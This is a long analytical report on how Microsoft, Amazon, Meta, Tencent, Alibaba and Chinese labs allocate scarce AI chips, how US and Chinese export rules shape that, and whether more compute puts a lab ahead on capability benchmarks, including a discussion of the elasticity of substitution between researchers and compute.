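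Microsoft's own models may be valuable mainly because they free up GPUs. Microsoft said that its image model had cut GPU costs by up to 84% in PowerPoint, and its voice model by 89% in Dynamics, its software for managing customers and finances. GPUs that Copilot no longer needs can serve Azure customers, so the research can pay for itself within months, even if it doesn't produce a model that beats OpenAI's.

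Renting capacity to OpenAI probably didn't cause MAI's weak position. Until the October 2025 agreement, Microsoft's contract with OpenAI limited its freedom to pursue the most general kinds of AI by itself. Microsoft also had little reason to use its chips to build a competing model while it had access to OpenAI's models. It owns shares in OpenAI and Anthropic, its two largest AI suppliers. It recorded a $3.2 billion gain on Anthropic in the quarter to June, so it profits when Claude does well even if a MAI model loses a customer.

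### Amazon supplies the leaders

Amazon Web Services (AWS) is the largest cloud provider, and its third-quarter growth was the fastest in nearly five years, according to Amazon (2026). *Amazon Posts Record 13.9% Operating Margin as AWS Sales Jump 39%* (2026), Newsroom America's summary of the company's release, reports that AWS's operating income rose from $11.4 billion to $17.8 billion in a year. The higher figure is about 39 cents of profit per dollar of sales.

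Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, has said that AWS's capacity is booked for 2026 and most of 2027, Bishop reports. This is better evidence than the secondhand remark, which Pichai discussed, that Amazon was sold out until 2028, though it is a weaker claim. On the October call, Jassy said Amazon was installing an AI chip about every 14 seconds and customers were taking capacity almost as fast, according to *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results* (D'Innocenzio, 2026). At that pace, Amazon would install about 2.3 million chips a year.

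Amazon expects to spend $220 billion in 2026, and its capital spending in the third quarter was about 1.6 times AWS's revenue. Over the twelve months to September, its free cash flow was minus $42.4 billion. *现金流“烧穿了”！亚马逊电话会* (鲍, 2026) reports that Jassy expects spending to rise significantly again in 2027 and AWS to grow by more than 40% in each of the next two years, which would nearly double its sales. The spending makes sense to investors only if they trust that forecast.

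### What Amazon gets from Anthropic

Amazon had invested $8 billion in Anthropic by the end of 2024, before the larger agreement of April 2026. In October 2025 it opened Project Rainier, a group of data centres with nearly 500,000 of its Trainium 2 chips, and Anthropic was the main user.

Anthropic's payments explain only part of AWS's growth. About half of the $9.9 billion that Anthropic spent on compute in the third quarter probably went to SpaceX, leaving at most $4.9 billion for Amazon, Google and everyone else. Even if Amazon had received all of that, it would have been about 11% of AWS's revenue and a little over a third of the $13.0 billion year-over-year increase in AWS's quarterly sales. Amazon must have received less, because Google also supplies Anthropic with a lot of compute. This estimate leaves out what AWS earns when its customers use Claude through Bedrock.

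Anthropic matters more to Amazon as a user of Trainium. A company that designs a new AI chip needs a demanding customer who will adapt its software to the chip and find the chip's faults. Amazon also avoids paying Nvidia's prices when Anthropic accepts Trainium chips. According to 鲍, customers' commitments to spend on Trainium and Graviton, Amazon's own CPU, grew more than twentyfold in a year. Anthropic's example probably helped persuade other customers, but the figure combines two kinds of chip, so it doesn't show how much of the demand is for AI. Amazon plans to offer Trainium outside its own data centres at the end of 2027, following Google's sales of TPUs.

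Amazon's shares in Anthropic also bring in paper profits. It recorded a pre-tax gain of $9.5 billion on them in the third quarter of 2025, nearly as much as AWS's operating income that quarter. The gain made the following year's net income look worse by comparison, even though the business had grown.

### Did Amazon choose to be a supplier?

Amazon introduced its own models, called Nova, in December 2024 and a second generation a year later. They are mostly inexpensive models for business use and haven't competed with Claude, GPT or Gemini for the lead. Amazon's voice assistant, Alexa+, uses Claude as well as Nova.

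Amazon's record supports the view that it wanted to be a supplier. It opened Bedrock to other companies' models and first invested in Anthropic in 2023, more than a year before Nova existed. Its online shop also sells many companies' products. 鲍 reports that customers' token use on Bedrock grew nearly seventeenfold in the year to October 2026. Jassy thinks Bedrock could become as large as EC2, AWS's service for renting out ordinary computers.

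Jassy explains this by arguing that no single model will win. According to *Amazon Q3 Earnings* (Millward, 2026), he expects six to eight models to be able to handle at least 95% of workloads within two to three years. If he is right, models will be fairly easy to replace, and the company that owns the chips will lose little by not having the best model. But a company without a leading model has a strong incentive to make this forecast.

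Jassy's example also only partly supports his view. He recalled that people once expected TensorFlow, Google's software for building AI models, to dominate, and that its rival PyTorch is now much bigger. This shows that an early leader can lose, but it also shows customers settling largely on one product, which Jassy says won't happen with models.

Amazon seems to have chosen to sell other companies' models, but it probably didn't choose for its own Nova models to be weaker. A chip shortage doesn't explain Nova's position very well, because Amazon could have kept Trainium chips that it supplied to Anthropic. It may have judged that Anthropic would make better use of them. By the earlier formula, supplying a rival does Amazon little harm because Nova has few customers to lose, and Amazon's shares in Anthropic offset some of that harm.

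Amazon's strategy is riskiest if one or two labs keep a long lead, because they could bargain hard over price and Amazon would have no strong model to offer instead. OpenAI's models are now on Bedrock, which reduces this risk because Amazon no longer relies on Claude alone. Anthropic has promised to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon by 2036, but that is only about $11 billion a year, or 6% of AWS's current annual revenue. Losing Anthropic's business would hurt Amazon much less than losing the customers who come to AWS for Claude.

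### Meta had chips to spare

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, built its data centres for its own advertising systems and AI models. Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, told investors in October 2025 that outside companies often asked Meta for compute. If Meta built too much, he said, it could sell some or slow construction until its own needs caught up.

In early July 2026, the press reported that Meta had spare compute and might sell some of it. Shares in AI companies fell. A surplus at one of the largest chip buyers could mean smaller orders for chipmakers, and more capacity for sale would push down the rents that neoclouds charge. Analysts argued that the surplus was specific to Meta and didn't mean the industry had overbuilt.

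The analysts were probably right about that summer. In July, SemiAnalysis found only a few neoclouds still offering one-year rentals. At the end of the month, Hood told an analyst worried about overbuilding that demand exceeded supply "in a relatively extreme moment". Microsoft benefits from saying so, but Azure's sales growth then sped up, even though customers could have gone elsewhere if chips had been idle across the industry in July.

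Meta had also bought compute faster than it developed models people wanted. Its Llama 4 models disappointed many developers in April 2025, and Meta then reorganised its AI work and hired expensive researchers from other labs. Chips it ordered for its next models could easily have arrived before those models were ready. Meta had also agreed to rent compute from others, including about $14 billion worth from CoreWeave, and it may have had to pay whether or not it needed the capacity.

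Hood described how Microsoft avoids this problem. About two thirds of its capital spending goes on CPUs and GPUs, which it can order fairly late, and it can give spare machines to either Azure or its own products. Meta can delay orders too, but it has fewer ways to use chips that have already arrived.

### What Meta has done since

Meta launched Muse, a personal AI agent, about two months after the reports. Zuckerberg said in October that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up accounts in the first month and a half (Global News, *Meta's AI strategy focused on Muse growth as legal challenges dent earnings*, 2026). In its third-quarter release, Meta called Muse Wonder, a model it launched that quarter, "our first frontier model" (Meta, 2026), which amounts to an admission that its earlier models were behind.

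Agents use far more compute than chatbots, so Muse could absorb a large part of a surplus. But the number of accounts doesn't show how often people use it. Zuckerberg plans to make Muse ten times more compute-efficient within a year and expects it to earn large profits within several years, according to 东方财富网's *Muse点燃AI增长新叙事！Meta财报会* (2026). If Meta reaches that efficiency target, Muse's use would have to grow tenfold to keep the same chips busy.

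Meta is still building quickly. Its capital spending nearly doubled in a year (Gerut, 2026, *Meta's revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion*). Costs grew by 68%, much faster than revenue, and operating income fell 37% to $13.0 billion. Legal settlements worth billions caused some of that fall, so AI spending doesn't explain all of it. Meta would probably have spent less on capacity if it expected a lasting surplus, although much of the capital spending pays for orders it placed before July.

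Meta still earns nearly all its revenue from advertising, so any compute it has sold is too little to matter much to its accounts. Renting out 100,000 GPUs at the price Google pays SpaceX would bring in about $10 billion a year. That is about 4% of Meta's revenue at the third-quarter rate, but close to a fifth of its operating income. If the chips would otherwise be idle, most of the rent would be profit.

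Meta would find it hard to build a cloud business like Azure, which needs sales staff, billing, technical support and software that suits thousands of companies. It could more easily follow SpaceX and rent a whole site to one lab. A contract with a short notice period would let Meta take the chips back if Muse grew quickly. But the lab most likely to want a large site would also be competing with Muse Wonder.

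Press reports in late November again described spare capacity at Meta, this time as SpaceX was cutting the rents it charged. Muse may have used less capacity than Meta hoped, or new chips may have arrived faster than Muse could use them. Either way, Meta would probably get less for its spare chips than before those cuts.

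## How do Chinese companies split scarce chips?

Tencent and Alibaba have the opposite problem to Meta. They have large cloud businesses and plenty of customers, but can't buy enough advanced chips. Elsewhere, the shortage comes mostly from limited factory and power-line capacity. In China, the US and Chinese governments add to it by restricting which chips companies can buy, import or rent.

### Two sets of rules

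The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. In January 2026 it began reviewing applications to export Nvidia's H200 chip case by case, and it approved sales to ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and TikTok's owner ByteDance, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of these chips in the quarter to 25 October. On 17 November its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the shipments had stopped. She didn't say why or whether they would resume.

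Beijing also limits purchases of American chips, because it wants Chinese companies to depend less on American technology. In July officials told several companies that they could buy some H200s for training but should favour Chinese chips for serving. *Game-changer?* (Feng, 2026) cites analysts who saw this as a way to "temporarily ease the training bottleneck". The first H200s under Chinese import licences went to ByteDance and Tencent in August. Each company's US licence reportedly covered up to 100,000 chips, but most had to stay outside the mainland, according to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026).

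By early November several big internet companies had received about 10,000 H200s each, and about 600,000 more were waiting in Hong Kong for Beijing's approval, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). The 600,000 figure comes from two unnamed people and is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's sales. At roughly $25,000 a chip, $2.4 billion in sales would cover fewer than 100,000 chips, so the rest would have to come from earlier quarters or other sellers. But even a much smaller stockpile would mean chips were sitting in a warehouse while companies with money and a US licence wanted them.

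Demand for H200s in China was so strong that at the end of October sellers were asking more than 6 million yuan, or about $900,000, for a server with eight of them, roughly three times the price a year earlier. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent also ordered more than 3 million RTX Pro 5500s, a weaker Nvidia card that US rules allow, worth over $35 billion at list price.

Chinese companies could also rent Nvidia chips in other countries, but a new US rule restricted this on 19 November. The US export-control office, BIS (2026), says the rule is meant to stop companies from getting around the chip restrictions through data centres in third countries. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters now need a licence for advanced chips if they know a data centre will use them to provide "significant" compute to companies headquartered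 in China.

The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An H200 scores about 15,800, so a data centre reaches the threshold with about 760 of them. Linked data centres count as one. Operators that already supply more than the threshold to Chinese companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, except for companies based in the United States.

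Chinese and US rules now conflict. Beijing made Chinese companies keep most of their H200s abroad, and Washington now wants a licence for large data centres abroad that serve those companies.

### Tencent put itself first

The president of Tencent, which owns the messaging app WeChat, told analysts in November 2025 that when AI chips are short, "we actually prioritize internal use" over renting them out, according to DealStreetAsia's *China's Tencent says chip shortage curbs cloud growth despite strong Q3 results*. The president, Martin Lau, said cloud revenue would otherwise be growing faster, but he gave no figure for the lost sales.

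Tencent's capital spending fell 24% from a year earlier to 13 billion yuan that quarter. Its managers blamed the supply of chips and said the strategy hadn't changed, according to Yicai Global's *Tencent's Third Quarter Profit Jumps 19% as AI Investment Bears Fruit*. Lau also said Tencent had enough GPUs for its own use, according to Sun's *Tencent Says It Has Sufficient GPUs for HunYuan Model*. Together these statements mean that cloud customers bore nearly all the shortage, much as Azure's customers did when Microsoft put Copilot first.

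A year later, in its results for the third quarter of 2026, Tencent attributed faster cloud growth, now 35%, partly to giving more compute to GPU rental and to its service for running models on customers' behalf. Capital spending was 81.4 billion yuan, more than six times the year-earlier figure. Tencent probably kept much the same priorities but now had enough chips to meet lower ones. GPU rental revenue grew by more than 30%, about as fast as the cloud business as a whole, so rental wasn't displacing other cloud services or losing ground to them.

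Tencent had to pay early for this capacity. 智东西's *资本开支暴涨528%！腾讯继续加码AI，WorkBuddy登顶国内AI用量第一* (2026) calculates that the company prepaid about 86 billion yuan for compute in the quarter, which pushed its free cash flow to minus 69.1 billion yuan. Tencent expects capital spending to stay near its current peak through 2027, according to Yicai Global's *Tencent’s Capex to Remain at Peak Levels Through 2027* (2026).

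Tencent's own products still use a great deal of compute and earn little from it. WorkBuddy, its AI agent for office work, has more than 10 million daily users, who consume over 100 trillion tokens a day. In November its annualized revenue was a little over $500 million, or about 1.4 cents per million tokens. Many of those tokens probably take little compute to process, because an agent resends the same background text with each request, and many users probably pay nothing. Tencent's new AI products cut its operating profit by about 15.2 billion yuan ($2.3 billion) in the quarter. It has reduced spending on one of them, the chatbot Yuanbao, because the results were disappointing.

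The November rules moved the shortage from Tencent's cloud to its research. Lau said they reduced the compute Tencent could use, whether rented or its own, and that the next generation of its Hunyuan model might take longer. James Mitchell, the chief strategy officer, didn't expect the rules to slow the cloud's growth, because WorkBuddy and the models Tencent runs for customers can work on Chinese chips. So giving its own models priority doesn't protect a company's research if it loses the chips that training needs.

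### Alibaba's own chips

Alibaba is responding to the shortage by making its own accelerators. Its chip unit, T-Head, will supply the vast majority of its new AI chips after 2027, according to Yicai Global's *China’s Alibaba to Use More Domestic Computing Power* (2026). Eddie Wu, the chief executive, said in November 2026 that the best of these chips would go first to Alibaba's own models and to key partners. For serving models, Alibaba will buy a mix of chips, including some from other Chinese makers.

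He didn't name the partners. Alibaba has invested in Moonshot, the lab behind the Kimi models, so some of Alibaba's best chips could well go to a competitor of Qwen, as Google's go to Anthropic.

The table compares the two companies from July to September 2026, in billions of yuan. One billion yuan was worth about $150 million.

| | Tencent | Alibaba |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud revenue | Not published | 61.0 |
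| Cloud growth in a year | 35% | 53% |
| Capital spending | 81.4 | 50.5 |
| Capital spending a year earlier | 13.0 | About 31.5 |
| Free cash flow | −69.1 | −34.5 |
| Loss on AI models and apps | About 15.2 | 10.5 |

The Alibaba figures come from *云业务利润倍增、千问百亿投入，阿里Q3资本开支504.77亿* (饶, 2026). The two losses cover somewhat different products. Alibaba's loss on Qwen was larger than the 8.8 billion yuan its cloud business earned.

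Alibaba's cloud customers don't seem to have been short of chips so far. Sales to outside customers rose 64%, faster than total cloud sales, according to Telecompaper's *Alibaba revenue jumps 10% in September quarter on AI cloud growth* (2026). Sales to Alibaba's own businesses must therefore have grown more slowly. But Alibaba sets the prices it charges itself, so revenue doesn't reliably show who got the chips.

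Wu expects slower cloud growth next year, with a target of 30% to 45% for the year starting in April 2027. 饶 reports that he linked the target to the new export rules and uncertain supplies. At the current rate of sales, ten percentage points of growth are worth about $3.7 billion a year. Alibaba may also cut its long-term building plans, which Sean (2026), in *Alibaba Cloud*, puts at 20 gigawatts. Wu said growth should pass 50% again in the second half of 2028, once Chinese chips are plentiful.

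That forecast depends on T-Head. Wu said Alibaba was already using its own chips to train the next Qwen and expected them to handle the very largest training runs by early 2027. He didn't say how much of the current training ran on them. Training a Qwen model from start to finish on T-Head chips, and disclosing how many chips it used and how long it took, would be much stronger evidence than a growth target. Accounts of the call also disagree about when Alibaba's spending will peak. Yicai Global reported that Alibaba was moving past its heaviest spending, while 饶 reported Wu saying that the heaviest period runs from 2027 to mid-2028.

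ByteDance holds no public earnings calls, so little is known about how it splits chips between its own apps and its cloud, Volcano Engine. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that ByteDance and Alibaba were training models in South-East Asian data centres to use Nvidia chips. If ByteDance still relies on those sites, the February deadline could hurt it more than it hurts Tencent or Alibaba. The US rule exempts commercial recommender systems, which might protect TikTok's video recommendations but wouldn't clearly cover a chatbot.

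### Labs without a cloud

DeepSeek, Moonshot and Zhipu (known abroad as Z.ai) have no large cloud business to take chips from. In the first half of 2025, Tencent's capital spending was more than 30 times Zhipu's compute bill, though not all of Tencent's spending was on AI. When demand grows faster than its chip supply, a lab of Zhipu's size has to turn customers away, charge more or do less research.

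In January 2026 Zhipu cut daily sales of its coding subscription to about a fifth of their previous level, and in February it raised prices by 30% or more. The sales cap is better evidence of a shortage than Anthropic's usage limits, because Zhipu was refusing people who would have paid the posted price. In February 2025 DeepSeek similarly stopped accepting new payments for its API for almost three weeks. It then offered discounts of up to 75% during the night in China, probably because it, like Anthropic in March 2026, had spare chips at night.

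Labs have had mixed results with Chinese chips. According to the Financial Times, DeepSeek tried to train a successor to its R1 model on Huawei's Ascend chips in 2025, failed, and went back to Nvidia for training while using Ascend for serving. Zhipu said in January 2026 that it had trained an image model entirely on Ascend hardware. That was progress, but image models are usually much smaller than frontier language models.

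Renting abroad is now harder for Chinese labs as well. DeepSeek trained its V3 model in 2024 on 2,048 Nvidia H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China. A foreign data centre offering a Chinese lab the same cluster today would be at nearly three times the US threshold. A lab could still rent a few hundred chips for experiments or serving customers.

### Has scarcity made Chinese labs more efficient?

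V3 is the clearest case in favour. Nvidia had given the H800 slower links to other chips to comply with the export rules of the time, so DeepSeek's engineers set aside 20 of each chip's 132 processing units to manage the traffic between chips. They would have had little reason to do this with H100s. The final training run took about 2.8 million GPU-hours, or about $5.6 million at $2 an hour. That excludes earlier experiments, which usually cost far more.

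V3 also uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion weights for each token, which saves a lot of arithmetic. Tencent's Hy4 flash, released in November 2026, takes the same approach, using 12 billion of its 224 billion weights, and costs 95% less than the full Hy4. Tencent presents this as a way to get more tokens from a fixed number of GPUs.

But Google researchers developed this design years before the export rules, and American labs, including Anthropic, also cut their costs quickly. Any company with many users and few chips wants models that are cheap to run. Scarcity has probably made Chinese labs work harder on efficiency and shaped particular techniques, such as DeepSeek's, but it is hard to show that they have become more efficient than their American rivals. Some of their progress may also come from copying American models. Anthropic, which competes with DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax,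 said in February 2026 that the three had used thousands of fake accounts to train their models on Claude's answers.

Measuring efficiency properly would require comparing each model's results with the total compute its lab used to develop it, including failed runs. Zhipu and MiniMax publish financial accounts, which at least give yearly totals. DeepSeek publishes almost nothing about its experiments.

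The link between scarcity and open weights is weaker. A lab that publishes its weights lets other companies run the model on their own machines, so it can win users without having the chips to serve them. This suits DeepSeek and Moonshot. As this argument would predict, Alibaba, which can serve models from its own cloud, did not publish the weights of Qwen3-Max, its largest model of 2025. But Tencent released Hy4 as an open model just after increasing its chip spending sixfold, and Meta published Llama's weights when it had more chips than almost anyone. Lesser-known labs also have good reasons to publish weights that have nothing to do with chips, such as winning over developers who wouldn't send their data to a Chinese company.

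### How far behind are they?

The best Chinese models are probably some months behind the best American ones. Epoch AI estimated in early 2026 that they had trailed by seven months on average since 2023. When Tencent released Hy4 on 4 November, the model ranked first among Chinese models and among open models worldwide on Agent Arena, which compares how well AI agents carry out tasks, so at least one closed model from outside China must have ranked higher. A rank doesn't show how large the gap is, and Tencent chose which ranking to advertise. An outside group could estimate the gap in months by running Hy4 and the leading American models on the same tasks and finding when an American model first did as well.

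Hy4 is also weak evidence about the November rules, because Tencent finished training it before they took effect. Hy4's successor will be a better test. Lau has warned that it may be late, so a delay would fit his account, but AI models are often late for reasons unrelated to chips.

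## Does more compute put a lab ahead?

In the summer of 2026 Meta had chips to spare and no leading model, while Chinese labs with far fewer chips were only months behind the best labs. Single cases like these can support almost any view of how much compute matters. A fairer test is to measure every lab's standing the same way and compare it with how much compute the lab had.

### Measuring who is ahead

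The broadest measure of capability is the Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI. Epoch AI combines each model's results on many benchmarks (standard sets of test questions or tasks) into one score, on a scale set so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. Epoch AI reports that the highest score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models. At that rate, a lab that is 7 points behind the leader is about six months behind.

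Converting score gaps to months gives only a rough estimate. Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by 8 points on average, which would be almost seven months at the usual pace, but it put the average lag at four months. Scores are also uncertain by several points. Claude Fable 5, the top model in mid-August, scored 162.5, but its true score could plausibly be from about 159 to 166. Old scores can also change because Epoch refits the whole scale as new results come in.

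The ranking also depends on the subject. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 170 on mathematics and 164 on software engineering, where Claude Fable 5.1 scored 167. SemiAnalysis built its own benchmark from 206 tasks in fields such as chip design, finance and law. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on that benchmark but considered it weak at software engineering. They called Claude Fable 5.2 smart but expensive.

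Benchmarks wear out as well. Artificial Analysis (2026), which publishes a rival index, dropped a well-known science test in September because the best models had nearly mastered it. It gave more weight to private tests, which developers can't train for. A high score doesn't guarantee useful work either. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra top the ECI, but neither met Epoch's standard for its own employees on a set of real tasks, as Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*

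Revenue measures a lab's standing with customers, and it can rise sharply even when the lab trails on the ECI. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, but at the end of that quarter its best public model was 3.6 points, or about three months, behind OpenAI's. Businesses were spending heavily on coding agents, so a general index probably left out much of what they wanted from Claude.

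The pace of research is the hardest to measure because labs don't publish unfinished work. Points gained per year are a usable substitute, though they cover only public models, and labs that are behind gain points more easily. From the end of 2024 to mid-August 2026, OpenAI's best score rose by about 12 points a year, the slowest rate of any large American lab, while Anthropic's rose by about 17.

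### Compute against scores

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute each of five labs was using at the end of 2025, for research and serving combined, in Nvidia H100 equivalents. The table compares those estimates with each lab's best public model as of mid-August 2026, because a model released in the summer mostly reflects chips that were running months earlier.

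The last column shows what the gaps would be if compute alone decided them. OpenAI's compute roughly quadrupled each year while the top score rose 14 points a year. A doubling would therefore add at most 7 points, since better algorithms and training data must have caused part of the rise.

| Lab | Compute, millions of H100 equivalents (90% range) | Best public model | ECI | Gap to OpenAI, in points | Gap if compute alone decided |
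|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 (1.25–2.19) | GPT-5.5 Pro | 161.7 | – | – |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 (1.01–2.55) | Gemini 3.7 Flash | 157.1 | −4.6 | −1.0 |
| Anthropic | 1.19 (0.84–1.72) | Claude Fable 5 | 162.5 | +0.8 | −3.9 |
| Meta | 1.00 (0.61–1.64) | Muse Spark 1.2 | 155.2 | −6.5 | −5.7 |
| SpaceX | 0.62 (0.55–0.70) | Grok 4.6 | 156.2 | −5.6 | −10.5 |

Labs with more compute tended to score higher, but the relationship was loose. The three labs with the most compute had the three best models, though not in the same order, and shuffling the five scores at random would produce an equally good match about one time in six. Meta scored about as well as its compute would predict, SpaceX much better, and Google worse.

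Anthropic looks like the clearest exception, since it had the highest score with about two thirds of OpenAI's compute. Part of the explanation is that the two labs were probably closer in research compute. OpenAI split its compute about evenly between research and serving in 2025, which left about 870,000 H100 equivalents for research. If Anthropic used 60% of its chips for research, in line with its spending that year, it had about 710,000. That difference predicts a gap of only 2 points, well within the error of the scores.

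Anthropic and OpenAI look further apart in spending than in power capacity. Anthropic spent about 42% as much on cloud compute as OpenAI did in 2025, yet had around three quarters of its power capacity at the end of the year, according to a leaked OpenAI memo that Epoch AI used. The memo's figure for Anthropic's capacity is a competitor's estimate, so it isn't ideal evidence. Epoch suggests that Anthropic may have added most of its capacity late in the year, or paid less per chip because it used so many Trainium chips and TPUs. If the second explanation is right, Anthropic's spending understates its compute relative to OpenAI's. Either way, comparing the two labs' spending is a poor test of whether more compute puts a lab ahead.

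Google is harder to explain. Epoch's evidence weakly suggests that DeepMind had around a million H100 equivalents for research alone, more than OpenAI. Google's August score is partly a result of timing, because every model it had added to the index since February was a lighter one, such as the Flash series. By late October its larger Gemini 4 Argon had reached 166, level with Fable 5.1 and behind only Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). A table made then would have shown a better fit between compute and score.

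A company can own many chips without giving them to its researchers, so large owners with weak models are poor evidence about the value of compute. Google owned about 5 million H100 equivalents at the end of 2025, three times what OpenAI used, but Epoch AI guesses in *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) that slightly under half of Google's working chips served DeepMind. Meta owned about 2.3 million and used many of them to choose which posts and advertisements to show people. Amazon was not short of chips or money in December 2024, but its Nova Pro scored 123.9, below the GPT-4 that OpenAI had released 21 months earlier.

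### What happened when capacity changed

Comparing a lab with its own past removes some of the differences between companies. The next table shows how many points each lab's best public model was behind the best from any lab.

| | End of 2024 | End of 2025 | End of April 2026 | Mid-August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Google | 7.5 | 2.0 | 7.1 | 5.4 |
| Anthropic | 8.4 | 5.1 | 5.8 | 0 |
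| Meta | 13.7 | 22.0 | 9.2 | 7.3 |
| SpaceX (xAI) | 11.9 | 8.2 | 9.6 | 6.3 |
| Best Chinese lab | 9.6 | 8.6 | 10.7 | 5.2 |

Anthropic's record fits the view that compute matters. Its compute rose from about 209,000 H100 equivalents at the end of 2024 to 1.19 million a year later, which took it from 54% to 68% of OpenAI's. Its models then went from 8.4 points behind to slightly ahead. Amazon's Project Rainier supplied much of the increase in compute. It opened in October 2025, early enough to help with models released the following summer.

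Colossus 1 came too late to have put Anthropic ahead. Anthropic rented it in early May 2026 and took the lead on 9 June, when it released Fable 5. Five weeks is too short to plan, train and test a frontier model. The site could have freed some of Anthropic's other chips for the last stages of the work, but Anthropic mostly wanted it to serve customers.

Grok fell behind before SpaceX began renting out chips and regained ground afterward, so the timing doesn't suggest that the rentals set it back. Grok 4 was 0.6 points behind the best model when xAI released it in July 2025. By the end of April 2026, just before the first rental, Grok was 9.6 points behind. It then closed about a third of the gap by mid-August, while Anthropic was using Colossus 1. But the summer models probably still drew on work from before the rentals, and SpaceX's total capacity had more than tripled in a year, so Grok's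 researchers may have had at least as many chips as before.

Google set a new record in November 2025, was about six months behind in April, and was back near the top by October. No known change in its compute was large enough to explain this. Its fleet grew throughout, and the 110,000 GPUs it arranged to rent from SpaceX are few compared with what DeepMind already used. The swings probably depended on when Google finished its large models.

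Meta had the worst return on its chips. In late 2024 it built a cluster of 100,000 H100s, which it used for Llama 4, and the best Llama 4 model on the index scored 133.0 in April 2025. DeepSeek's V3, trained on 2,048 chips, had scored 133.1 the previous December. Meta then hired new researchers at great cost, and its Muse Spark model scored 152.6 a year after Llama 4. That gain of almost 20 points was faster than the frontier's, but Meta was also adding chips.

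US restrictions on chip sales to China come close to an experiment on whether compute puts a lab ahead. Normally a lab's success affects how many chips it can buy, but the US government restricted sales for reasons unrelated to the quality of any one lab's models. If compute decided which labs lead, the gap between American and Chinese models should have widened as American labs added chips. Instead it narrowed from 9.6 points at the end of 2024 to 5.2 in August 2026, though it had been wider in April. Chinese companies could still rent Nvidia chips abroad for most of that period, and some may have trained on answers from American models, which makes this a weaker test. Developers of open-weight models also seem to tune them to benchmarks more aggressively than other developers do, which would make the gap look smaller than it is.

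### Can better researchers make up for fewer chips?

Compute would matter less to a lab's standing if skilled people could replace it. A good researcher can design a small experiment that answers the same question as a big one, or see in advance that an idea won't work. Economists use the elasticity of substitution, σ, to measure how easily one input can replace another.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate it for AI research. They assumed that a lab's research effort F depends on its research compute K and its researchers' labour L in this way, where γ is the weight on compute:

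F = (γK^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ)L^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

When σ is above 1, a lab can largely make up for a shortage of compute with more research labour, or the reverse. When σ is 0, each experiment needs a fixed amount of both, so extra researchers add nothing without extra compute. Suppose the two inputs have equal weights and a lab gets ten times as much research labour but no more compute. Its research effort rises 4.6-fold if σ is 2.58, 2.9-fold if σ is 0.89, and not at all if σ is 0.

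Whitfill and Wu used prices to estimate how easily labs can replace researchers with compute, because nobody has run an experiment that gives some labs more researchers and others more chips. Chip time became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay between 2014 and 2024, and a lab that can replace researchers with compute should respond by using far more compute per researcher. They collected 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek, and estimated σ, the percentage rise in compute per employee for each 1% rise in pay relative to the price of compute.

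The first estimate of σ, the elasticity of substitution between compute and researchers, was 2.58, which suggested that the two were good substitutes. The second estimate counted how many near-frontier experiments a lab could afford instead of how much compute it had, because researchers may learn little from an experiment that is tiny next to the current frontier model. Chips were getting cheaper, but frontier models were growing faster, so the cost of one such experiment rose more quickly than researchers' pay. With this change, the estimate fell to −0.10. A negative σ is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from 0.

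Much of the conflict comes from the data. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research compute, so they assumed it was a third of training compute at every lab in every year, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. That ratio doesn't fit Epoch AI's later estimate that most of OpenAI's 2024 research spending went to experiments. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that both of their estimates could be wrong if the true ratio changed over the years. If it stayed constant, using the wrong ratio would not affect the estimates.

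The constant ratio is a particular problem for the second estimate. That regression controls for training compute, which is always exactly three times research compute in the data, so only headcount is left to vary. The result mainly reflects that labs kept hiring as pay rose, so it is very weak evidence about whether people can replace experiments.

The first estimate has a different problem. Labs may have bought more compute per person because they found that bigger models work better, regardless of chip prices, and this would wrongly appear in the regression as substitution. The estimate also falls from 2.58 to 1.49 with data from 2020 onwards, and to 0.89 with another method of pricing compute. Whitfill and Wu describe these results as similar, but a lab short of chips could make up for the shortage with researchers much more easily if σ were 2.58 than if it were just below 1.

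Earlier work offers little help in choosing a value for σ. *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022) assumed a σ of 1 for scientific research in general, then examined how well the data fit that assumption.

The lab with the most chips won't necessarily win, even if σ is low. If research needs compute and good people in fixed proportions, a lab that is short of good people wastes its extra chips. Meta in early 2025 looks a lot like that. If σ is high, a well-staffed lab can keep up with fewer chips, as Anthropic may have done.

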